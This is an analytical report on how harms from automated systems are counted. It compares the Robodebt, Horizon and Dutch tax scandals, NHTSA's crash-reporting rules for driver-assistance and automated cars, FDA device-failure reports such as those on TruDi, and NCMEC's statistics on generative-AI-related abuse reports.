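The Dutch model classified people, which is enough for the database. For the EU, it matters whether the model learned from data, as Amnesty reports it did. If so, a similar system introduced after December 2027 would probably also be high-risk, because it would help decide who receives public benefits. Discrimination against thousands of families would then be reportable under the European Commission's draft guidance.

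So an official European count would include one of these three scandals and about 6% of the people they harmed. Adding Robodebt would raise that share to 98%.

The but-for test ranks the three cases differently. Horizon passes most easily, because without its bugs there would have been no shortfalls to prosecute. Robodebt passes for most of its victims, since staff working by hand could hardly have raised so many debts. The case is weakest for the Dutch model, because it only chose whom to check, and officials then decided what each family owed. The Dutch model is the closest of the three to AI, so a count restricted to AI would keep that case even though its software probably contributed least to the harm.

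### How the AI Incident Database lists them

The AI Incident Database lists Robodebt as Incident 57, *Australian Automated Debt Assessment System Issued False Notices to Thousands*, and names Centrelink as the alleged developer of "an AI system". On the same page, annotators at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, note that the system "does not meet the CSET definition for AI" and is probably plain automation or a set of rules. The page also includes machine-generated labels from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which list AI as the main cause, the harm as unintentional and the type of risk as a lack of capability or robustness.

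A researcher who downloads the record could therefore count Robodebt as an AI failure or not, depending on which column they use. The CSET note is the most accurate of the three but the easiest to miss, because the annotators put it in a free-text field about the level of harm. Another field wrongly lists the system as not used in the public sector, though a government department ran it.

The AI Incident Database's page for the *Dutch Tax Authority* lists the Dutch case as Incident 101, titled "Dutch Families Wrongfully Accused of Tax Fraud Due to Discriminatory Algorithm". But the description attributes the accusations only "in part" to an algorithm that treated a second nationality as a risk factor. The record lists the tax authority as both the user of the system and one of the parties the system harmed.

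Only six news reports support that record, compared with 39 for Robodebt, and two of the six are about a different system, an algorithm that the city of Rotterdam used to choose welfare recipients for investigation. The consulting firm Accenture originally built it, and the city trained it on its own welfare data. Under the current guide, a separate system with separate victims would normally get its own record. The mix-up also matters for classification, because someone checking whether the tax authority's model used machine learning could easily rely on evidence about Rotterdam's algorithm. CSET's annotators were cautious here too, writing in the AI Incident Database that the tax model was "described as" a self-learning black box.

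Horizon doesn't seem to have a record in the database. That is consistent with the database's current rules, but odd given that Robodebt has one. Neither program learned from data or recognised patterns, and it is hard to write a definition of AI that includes Robodebt's division by 26 but excludes Horizon's double-entry bookkeeping. A more likely explanation is that the press called one program "robo-debt" and the other an IT system, and for years the editors used such descriptions to decide which reports to include. AIAAIC's wider rule, which covers algorithms and automation, would admit all three systems.

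### Does leaving them out hide the harm?

Many regulators and campaigners see little point in separating AI from other software. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands July 2023* (2023) deliberately doesn't separate algorithms from AI, and covers everything from "a single static algorithm" to neural networks. *How can government avoid the next Horizon scandal*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, uses the Post Office case to warn ministers about machine learning. Its first lesson is that people shouldn't over-rely on machines, since Post Office investigators treated Horizon as infallible even though they accepted that it had flaws. If officials defer to accounting software as readily as to a neural network, a definition that separates the two will leave out most of the harm this deference causes.

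The inquiries largely support this account of the danger, which does not depend on a program being able to learn. The Horizon inquiry found that the Post Office presented the system's data as wholly reliable in case after case. *What can the Post Office ‘Horizon’ scandal teach about Artificial Intelligence deployment?* (2025), a conference paper on human factors, adds that confirmation bias affected the decisions to prosecute. According to the University of Queensland, people had overseen Australia's older debt-finding algorithms, and Robodebt removed that human oversight.

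It is less clear that the label hid anything. Horizon's victims went unheard because the Post Office denied that the system was at fault, and the editors of an incident tracker could not have changed that. The trade magazine Computer Weekly says it published its first article on the postmasters in May 2009, almost ten years after Horizon's launch. Before then, a tracker built on news reports would have had little to record, whatever its definition of AI.

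A duty to report might have worked sooner, because Fujitsu employees knew about the false data from the start. A narrow definition of AI could do harm here, because the EU's high-risk rules wouldn't require the supplier of a system like Horizon to report that its software was showing losses that hadn't happened. But a company prepared to let courts rely on faulty data might not have filed an honest report.

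### Does counting them blame the wrong thing?

Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence or bureaucratic bastardry?*, blame Robodebt on a "malign" bureaucratic process rather than on AI. They say the process was meant, directly or collaterally, to harm and stigmatise people on welfare. The Blavatnik School traces the scheme to a political culture that made scapegoats of welfare recipients. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023), in *Robodebt*, treat it as a failed public-sector IT project meant to save labour costs and recover more money. On any of these accounts, "AI failure" is a poor description of Robodebt, though a convenient one for the ministers and officials involved.

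Robodebt's software did the calculation it was given, and a flawless computer with the same instructions would have sent the same demands. The Guardian later reported a leak showing that unlawful debts predated 2015, so the government had been making the legal mistake before it automated the process. Automation made it practical to repeat that mistake hundreds of thousands of times. The MIT label "lack of capability or robustness" is wrong because it implies a technical weakness when the formula itself was unlawful.

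The argument is weaker for Horizon, where the technology was defective. Communications of the ACM's *How Software Bugs led to ‘One of the Greatest Miscarriages of Justice’* traces its arithmetic errors to flaws dating from its development. But bugs alone don't explain the prosecutions, and lawyers and researchers have looked for the reason courts believed the figures. Bentham's Gaze blames prosecutions in which the defence learned too little about the system's faults.

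A lawyer named Marshall, quoted by Computer Weekly, puts much of the blame on the repeal of a rule that required prosecutors to show a computer was working properly before they relied on its records. Without the rule, the burden of proof in practice fell on the postmaster. Marshall notes that the prosecutions match exactly the period after the repeal. But that period also began within months of Horizon's arrival in branches, so faults in the software would explain the timing equally well. The bugs and the repeal were probably both necessary for the prosecutions to happen.

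In the Netherlands, there is evidence both for and against counting the scandal as an AI failure. The repayment rule came from the law and from how officials and judges read it, and it would have ruined families whichever method the tax authority had used to find them. Bouwmeester therefore examines the affair as a failure of parliamentary and judicial control. But the model helped to decide which families faced that rule, and using nationality as a risk factor made some families more likely targets. Dutch authorities could punish this without calling it AI, and the government accepted a fine of €2.75 million for breaches of data protection law, as Dachwitz reports in *Dutch government to pay million Euro fine over racist data discrimination*.

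Officials trusted automation too much in all three scandals, but learning from data played a part in only one. A tracker could record overtrust and learning separately, which would let it include Horizon without implying that the software was intelligent. The difference still matters for preventing a repeat. Computer Weekly's opinion article *AI will create a thousand Post Office scandals* argues that Horizon's bugs came from shoddy testing while AI's errors are "foundational". Programmers could have found and fixed a bug that made Horizon record a deposit twice. Robodebt's problem was more legal than technical, and a learned risk model can discriminate even when its code has no bugs.

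Britain's Department for Work and Pensions already uses machine learning to flag people who may be committing benefit fraud, a task similar to the Dutch model's. According to the Public Law Project, the department's most senior civil servant told MPs that he "really hopes" it will not repeat the Post Office scandal.

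## Crashes of partly and fully automated cars in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, collects reports on crashes of automated cars without having to decide whether their software is AI. Its rules depend on how much of the driving the software does, and they distinguish software that helps a person drive from software that drives by itself. A lane-keeping program is covered whether it follows handwritten rules or uses a neural network, so nobody needs to argue about whether it is AI, as they do about Robodebt's division by 26.

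### Level 2 and automated driving systems

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) uses five levels of automation, which the Society of Automotive Engineers defined.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do | NHTSA's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Drive with full attention | Driver assistance, outside the reporting rules |
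| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Supervise constantly | Level 2 driver assistance |
| 3 | Drives in some circumstances | Be ready to take over on request | Automated driving system (ADS) |
| 4 | Drives within set limits, such as one city | Nothing within those limits | ADS |
| 5 | Drives in all circumstances | Nothing | ADS |

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name, because the driver has to watch the road throughout. Ford's BlueCruise is also Level 2. Some systems at this level let drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch the road.

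Whether a supervised car is classed as an ADS or as Level 2 assistance depends on what the company intends the finished system to do. NHTSA's definition of an ADS includes prototypes, "regardless of the presence of a safety operator", so a robotaxi on a test drive with an employee at the wheel is an ADS. A private Tesla has Level 2 assistance, even though its owner does much the same job as that employee. Companies have sometimes filed reports in the wrong class, according to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's web page for the data.

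Tesla has cars in both classes. In September 2026, a Model Y carrying two riders in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one rider later claimed to have sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in a registry of such reports, lists it as an ADS crash. If an owner using FSD (Supervised) had hit the same pothole in the same model, Tesla would have had to report the crash only if it learned of it and the outcome was serious, such as a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment.

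### Which crashes companies must report

The Standing General Order applies to named companies that make automated vehicles or their equipment, or that operate vehicles with an ADS. It covered 106 companies in 2026, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report. A company that fails to report faces a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

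A company must report a crash if it happened on a public road in the United States, the car's automation was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, the company has received notice of it, and the outcome was severe enough. Under NHTSA's definition, a car can be involved in a crash without hitting anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and causes two other cars to collide. The order requires companies to report such crashes whether or not the automation caused the harm, while the AI Incident Database's editors do consider whether it did.

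The original order of June 2021 gave companies one day to report serious crashes (FleetOwner, *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting*, 2021). NHTSA first amended it that August. A second amendment, in force from May 2023, allowed five days for less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). The third took effect on 16 June 2025 and made larger changes to which crashes qualify.

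| Outcome of the crash | Until June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Either class: a death, or someone goes to hospital | 1 day | 5 days |
| Either class: an airbag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| Level 2: a vehicle needs towing, with nothing worse | 5 days | No report |
| ADS: a vehicle needs towing, with nothing worse | 5 days | 5 days |
| ADS: only property damage, above $1,000 | Monthly | Monthly |
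| ADS: damage of $1,000 or less, and the ADS car hit something or was the only vehicle | Monthly | Monthly |
| ADS: damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the ADS car | Monthly | No report |

Before the third amendment, a crash in either class also qualified if it "involved" a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It now qualifies on that basis only if a vehicle struck that person.

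Suppose a car with Level 2 assistance drifts into a barrier and bends a wheel. Nobody is hurt and no airbag deploys, but the car has to be towed. Until June 2025, the car's maker had to report such a crash, but it no longer does. A robotaxi operator would still have to report the same crash within five days.

Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the removal of these towing cases and argued that NHTSA should strengthen the programme instead of scaling it back. NHTSA defends the narrower rules by saying that minor collisions rarely give its investigators anything to act on. But the $1,000 threshold may not exclude many minor collisions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, points out that a small bump can easily cost more than that if it damages a car's sensors.

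NHTSA has not changed the order since. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, the agency considered 14 public comments, kept the existing terms and announced plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The government is also developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

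### How many crashes there have been

Companies reported 392 crashes of cars with Level 2 assistance in the first ten and a half months of reporting, which ended on 15 May 2022, according to NHTSA's *Summary Report*. In May 2026 NHTSA estimated that it would receive about 3,704 such reports a year, which it said was consistent with the number arriving under the revised rules. That is roughly eight times the earlier rate, even though fewer kinds of crash now qualify. Much of the increase probably comes from wider use. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that Level 2 features were in just over a quarter of new vehicles for the 2021 model year and available in about half for 2025.

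*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026), an NHTSA presentation, counted 1,493 distinct ADS crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 2,668 on public roads up to August 2026, but excluded 218 whose descriptions showed that they were not crashes, were on private property or happened with the ADS switched off. That left 2,450, of which 828 happened by the end of 2024 (about 20 a month) and 1,622 in the next 20 months (about 81 a month).

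NHTSA expects about 5,425 ADS crashes a year. Jang found only 3,773 ADS filings of every kind, including duplicates, covering more than five years. The agency must be either expecting very rapid growth or overestimating.

Even the count of crashes without a human driver on board depends on how companies fill in the form. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, enters "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. Jang counts 456 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 if only those marked "None" qualify, all but one of them Waymo's. Including those with a remote operator raises the total to 576.

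### Why the two classes can't be compared

The count of 3,704 Level 2 reports a year isn't evidence that supervised cars are more or less dangerous than robotaxis because, as with chatbots, a raw count also depends on how much people use a system. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about these reports. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage. It describes the order as a way to get early warning of defects, not to produce comparative scorecards.

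Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they know about. Robotaxi operators monitor their fleets closely, but most cars with Level 2 assistance belong to private owners, and some can't send crash data to their makers. Consumer Reports (2026) gives two examples from an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board. Ford learned of a fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after it happened. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when investigators contacted the company. Ford collected data from its cars but had not designed the programme to transmit crash information.

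A company that collects less data from its vehicles can have a lower crash count. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to be required to identify and report crashes wherever they have the technical ability to monitor their vehicles. NHTSA kept the existing rule, noting that a company can receive notice of a crash from any source, including news reports and customer complaints.

An invented example shows how much mileage and detection can matter. A robotaxi fleet and a Level 2 system each have 100 reported crashes.

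| | Robotaxi fleet | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Miles driven | 50 million | 500 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 2 | 0.2 |
| Share of reportable crashes the company hears about | All | 1 in 5 |
| Reportable crashes per million miles | 2 | 1 |
| Share of all crashes that are reportable | All | 1 in 4 |
| All crashes per million miles | 2 | 4 |

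The Level 2 system appears to have a tenth of the other system's crash rate per mile when the missing crashes are left out, but twice its rate when they are included. Even the comparison in the last row isn't fair if one system drives mostly on motorways and the other in city traffic.

Crashes in the ADS files are often milder than those in ordinary accident statistics. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, tried to match Level 4 crashes with those that human drivers report to police. IIHS (2026) excluded 25% of the records because they were off public roads, involved manual driving or weren't crashes. It then excluded 78% of the rest as too minor, which left about 17 of every 100 original records.

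Towing is a poor measure of crash severity for robotaxis because operators collect a car that can't resume driving itself, even if it has little damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. If a serious crash is one with an injury above a set level, an airbag deployment or any tow, the files contain 1,052. The total falls to 384 if the only tows counted are those of the other party's vehicle.

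Many ADS crashes also involve another driver running into the automated car. In September 2026 a car hit a stationary Waymo from behind at a red light in Atlanta, and a Waymo passenger reported a moderate injury. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* includes the company's report. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars from 2021 to 2024, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind. Human drivers hit the vehicle in front as often as they were hit from behind.

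Researchers can make better comparisons when a company publishes its mileage. Jang cites a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues, which found that driverless Waymos had a police-reportable crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. But few companies publish the mileage needed for such a study.

### A system that hands back control one second before impact

Suppose a car with Level 2 assistance is travelling at 65 mph towards a stopped lorry. One second before impact, the system switches off and returns control to the driver. The car covers about 29 metres in that second, which leaves the driver almost no chance to avoid the crash. An airbag deploys, so the crash is severe enough to report. Whether it counts as a crash with driver assistance depends on how close to impact the system must have been on.

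| When the system was last engaged | Zero seconds | Five seconds | Thirty seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the moment of impact | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| 1 second before | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| 8 seconds before | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| 40 seconds before | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

A zero-second rule would leave out the example, and a company could lower its count by programming its system to switch off just before a collision. The rule would also leave out many crashes in which the driver braked at the last moment, since braking normally switches this kind of system off. In its 2024 report closing an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA examined how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

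In its own safety statistics, Tesla counts a crash against FSD (Supervised) if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before the crash. In a statement quoted in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, the company says that this includes cases in which the system "aborts on its own shortly before impact". Tesla would therefore count the example. Tesla described the same window for Autopilot in its 2020 Impact Report.

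The argument for 30 seconds concerns cases like the one in the third row. A driver might switch off the automated steering by nudging the wheel, not notice, and drift off the road eight seconds later. NHTSA says it kept the longer window because of this kind of confusion and the time needed to hand over control. Its definition of "engaged" also includes a failed attempt to switch the system on, since the driver may not realise that it failed. A five-second rule would miss most of these cases. Under Tesla's method, the missed crashes would presumably count as crashes of manually driven Teslas, which would raise the rate that Tesla compares with FSD's.

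The disadvantage of a long window is that it includes crashes in which a person took over in good time and then made an unrelated mistake. Jang excluded 174 of the 2,668 ADS crashes, or 6.5%, because, according to the crash descriptions, the system wasn't engaged. The share could well be higher for Level 2, where drivers are supposed to take over whenever something goes wrong. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants NHTSA to adopt a five-second window, as in UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance in Europe.

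It would be better for NHTSA to keep collecting these reports but record which level of automation was in use immediately before impact, as IIHS asks. Researchers could then apply a shorter window themselves.

Tesla also judges severity differently from NHTSA. It calls a collision "major" if an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset deploys. If a Tesla hit a pedestrian without setting off any of these, NHTSA would require a report, but Tesla wouldn't count a major collision. To estimate an average for all US drivers, Tesla uses police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Cars can need towing even when no airbag has deployed, which probably makes the average driver look worse compared with FSD. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could skew the average in either direction, and regards the comparison with its own manually driven cars as more direct.

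The safety researcher Phil Koopman approves of Tesla's decision to count crashes regardless of blame. But he argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the crash rate Tesla uses for comparison is too high for comparable vehicles, and that Tesla's analysis omits many significant factors.

### Is a supervised crash the driver's fault?

Carmakers want NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that no reporting should be mandatory for a system that requires the driver to pay attention and remain in control. On this view, a crash with Level 2 assistance is a crash by a human driver who was using a feature of the car, much like cruise control. The Alliance adds that the order will soon cover most new vehicles, and that NHTSA can learn about defects from customers' complaints and its older system of early-warning reports.

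The older reports are a weak substitute. According to NHTSA, they don't identify which vehicles have Level 2 assistance, arrive only every three months, and include a death only if someone has claimed that a defect was involved. The agency also says Level 2 reports under the order have informed numerous investigations.

Critics reply that a company is partly responsible for inattention that its product encourages, and NHTSA's Autopilot investigation supports them. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and set aside those where, for example, another vehicle was at fault or the evidence was unclear. It concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do, and that this gap led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes", as quoted by The Washington Times (2024). It identified at least 13 fatal crashes during the investigation. NHTSA also quotes Tesla's recall document, in which the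 company accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

In 59 of the 109 crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash. Carmakers can argue that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while critics can argue that a driver without Autopilot would probably have been watching the road. The critics have the better argument on whether to keep the reports, because NHTSA could hardly have found this pattern by looking only at crashes where the software was clearly at fault. But the carmakers are right that a Level 2 report doesn't show that the software failed.

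Two deaths in October 2025 show how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a crash was a failure of driver assistance. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in Florida and Arizona, where other vehicles hit them and killed the Tesla drivers. The news site Electrek matched both crashes to reports in which Tesla listed driver assistance as verified to be engaged and the car's speed as zero. Tesla had redacted the only three fields that companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential: the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions.

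Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret, and IIHS wants to stop companies from redacting whole crash descriptions. Without those descriptions, the public can't tell whether the software or the driver stopped each car. A system counts as "engaged" if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it may already have been off when the other vehicles hit.

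## Two US reporting forms: medical device failures and child sexual abuse material

NHTSA's crash reports record what class of automation a car had, but a report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a medical device failure may not show that the device contained AI. Companies that report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, can mark it as related to generative AI. However, most of the reports that NCMEC counted as AI-related in 2025 involved nothing that AI had made.

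### How device failures reach the FDA

The FDA keeps these reports in a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals have reporting duties. A manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It usually has 30 days, or five if it must act quickly to protect public health. Because such malfunctions count even when nobody was hurt, the rule covers many near misses that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out.

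Doctors and patients can also report voluntarily. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a report contains the names of the device and its manufacturer, the dates, an event type such as "malfunction", "injury" or "death", and written accounts of what happened and what the manufacturer did about it.

The duty to report doesn't depend on whether the device uses AI, so nobody has to settle the definition of AI before filing. But to count the AI cases, researchers have to match the device names in MAUDE against a separate FDA list of AI devices, which had 1,357 entries when Reuters used it. The FDA made the list by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms and says it isn't comprehensive. A device could be missing because its manufacturer described the software in other words. One product name can also cover older versions without AI and newer versions with it.

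When a device that contains AI fails, the AI may not be the cause. The FDA's problem codes are little help in telling whether it was. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the main code for software problems covers both ordinary programs and AI systems. A program that freezes and a model that has learned the wrong pattern can get the same code.

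The written accounts sometimes give more detail. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* quotes one attributing the mislabelling of fetal body parts in ultrasound images to a "faulty" AI algorithm. It also describes at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. The company attributed some of the others to user confusion or the way data were displayed, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each. Whether these reports count as 16 possible AI failures or one depends on whether one accepts the company's review.

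Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The true share involving AI failures could be higher, since a nurse may report a wrong reading without knowing what caused it, or lower, since much of a device's software has nothing to do with AI.

### The TruDi navigation system

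TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It had been on the market for about three years when its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the device. Until then, the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

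According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both sued in Texas, alleging that TruDi's AI had contributed. One also claims that the product was arguably safer before the change. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

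Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI.

Reports rose about ninefold, from 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years). As with car crashes, calculating the risk requires knowing how much people use the system, and MAUDE doesn't collect the number of operations. The next table combines the real numbers of reports with invented numbers of operations.

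| Operations a year, before and after | Reports per 1,000 operations before | Reports per 1,000 operations after | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.53 | 5.0 | About nine times higher |
| 5,000 and 20,000 | 0.53 | 1.25 | About twice as high |
| 5,000 and 50,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 | Slightly lower |

Even knowing the true number of operations wouldn't settle the matter, because the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and lawsuits can prompt people to report events they would otherwise have ignored. The machine-learning feature may also have arrived with other software changes.

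Acclarent described TruDi's AI as a feature that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Most of the injury reports instead allege that TruDi gave the wrong position for an instrument. A navigation system has to track instruments whether or not it also plans a route, so a wrong position could come from a part of TruDi that doesn't use machine learning.

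An FDA recall record describes one such fault, which affected one type of curette, a scraping instrument, when used with particular versions of TruDi's software. The displayed position of the tip differed from its real position, which could lead to leaks of cerebrospinal fluid or damage to the skull base. The FDA attributed the fault to software, and the manufacturer's stated reason doesn't mention AI. This doesn't rule out the AI feature as a cause of the other injuries, but it shows that a software error in TruDi isn't necessarily an AI error.

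The rise in reports justifies investigating TruDi, but it is weak evidence that AI injured 10 people. Investigators would learn more from the system's logs, if those show whether the AI feature was on and what the surgeon saw. The AI Incident Database's *TruPath* page, named after the feature, lists one of the strokes as Incident 1436, and the record includes the companies' denial. TruDi accounts for at least one incident in that database and at least 100 reports in MAUDE since 2021, but neither number is a count of the times the AI failed.

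### What researchers found in MAUDE

Babic and colleagues made the first systematic study of MAUDE reports on machine-learning devices. They linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a consumer blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The researchers warn against concluding that these two are unsafe, because their manufacturers may use the reporting system more diligently than others do.

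About 91% of the reports were classified as malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. Only two were classified as deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor. According to one report, the death was unrelated to the device. In the other, the user's husband described many health complications but did not indicate that the monitor was involved. A table of deaths linked to AI devices would still include both.

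One injury report followed a heart analysis that wrongly came back negative. The company later found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake. Several "malfunctions" of the glucose monitor were user errors. In one case, someone had used an expired cartridge of test strips.

Many reports are too incomplete to check. The place where the event happened was missing from all 943 reports. About 73% didn't show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general, and 32% had no event date. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) had the same problem with a sample of 429 reports. It classed 108 (25%) as potentially related to AI and found too little information to judge another 148 (34%). The share of reports in which AI might have played a part is therefore between 25% and 60%, and classing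 a report as "potentially related" requires little evidence.

A complete form would still miss some AI failures. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease. If she turns out to be healthy, her case alone doesn't show whether the device malfunctioned, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If the device gives the same 80% estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong with it. But a reporting system built around single events has nowhere to record that finding, and each of the 70 healthy patients, taken alone, would be consistent with a working device.

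A lack of reports isn't good evidence of safety either. Ren and colleagues looked for problems with 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found none for 826. Companies had nevertheless recalled 22 of those 826, about half of the 43 recalls in the sample. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for only 5.2% of devices, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or users may be less likely to recognise and report their errors, and it isn't possible to tell which from MAUDE.

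### What NCMEC's generative-AI label covers

NCMEC has run the CyberTipline, its national reporting service, since 1998. US companies must use it to report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM), online enticement and child sex trafficking that they become aware of on their services. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists 21.3 million reports for the year, all but about 170,000 of them from companies.

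In October 2023 NCMEC added a narrow option for companies to flag files as AI-generated. Boostport's *cybertipline* (2026), a software package for filing reports, is based on NCMEC's technical specification and includes the option as an optional yes-or-no tag on a file, for content "believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence". The tags for a whole report cover matters such as sextortion and spam but not AI, and there is no field for training data.

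The tag's literal wording covers only material that AI made, but companies use it more loosely, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The letter draws on interviews that she and her colleagues at Stanford University held with AI companies, other online services and NCMEC. A tick can mean that a user generated new abuse material, typed a request for it, or uploaded a known image as part of a prompt. It can also mean that the company found a known image in data it was about to use for training.

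NCMEC's published totals are broader still. They count reports with a "nexus" to generative AI. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, this covers AI-generated images and videos, along with other files, chats and activity in which generative AI was connected to the exploitation "in some way". In June 2026, US senator Jon Ossoff asked NCMEC to define "nexus" and to provide separate counts for reports involving chatbots and those involving AI-generated material (Ossoff 2026).

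### From 67,000 reports to 1.5 million

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page listed 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Its breakdown for 2025 shows that the 1.5 million total is a poor measure of AI-generated material.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Material that companies said they had found in training data, without Amazon's 1.1 million | Over 12,000 |
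| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file, with no text prompt included | Over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chats | Over 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | Over 133,000 |

Amazon's reports make up nearly three-quarters of the total. The company scans public web data for known abuse images before using the data to train its models. The AI Incident Database's rule would exclude these reports, because collecting data for AI training doesn't make an event an AI incident. The only row that clearly consists of AI-generated material has about 7,000 reports, or 0.5% of the total. The row with 145,000 reports probably includes more AI-generated material, since some of those users altered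 existing images.

In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". The newspaper corrected the article a day later to say the figure included attempts to create material, but Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the corrected version was still wrong. Bloomberg's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) revealed in January that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. The reports appeared instead to concern known images of real children.

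In April, Amazon (2026) told Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, that it had made 1,098,047 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material from its training-data scans in 2025. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671, a false-positive rate of 99.6%. Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to flag even doubtful matches. It says in its transparency report that it isn't aware of its models ever generating such material.

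By August 2026 NCMEC had changed the 2025 total on its page to "more than 400,000", while its annual report still gives 1.5 million. The revised page also counts over 200,000 reports with too little information, up from 133,000. With that change, the categories add up to roughly 400,000, which they didn't before. For about half of the remaining reports, nobody outside the companies knows what AI did.

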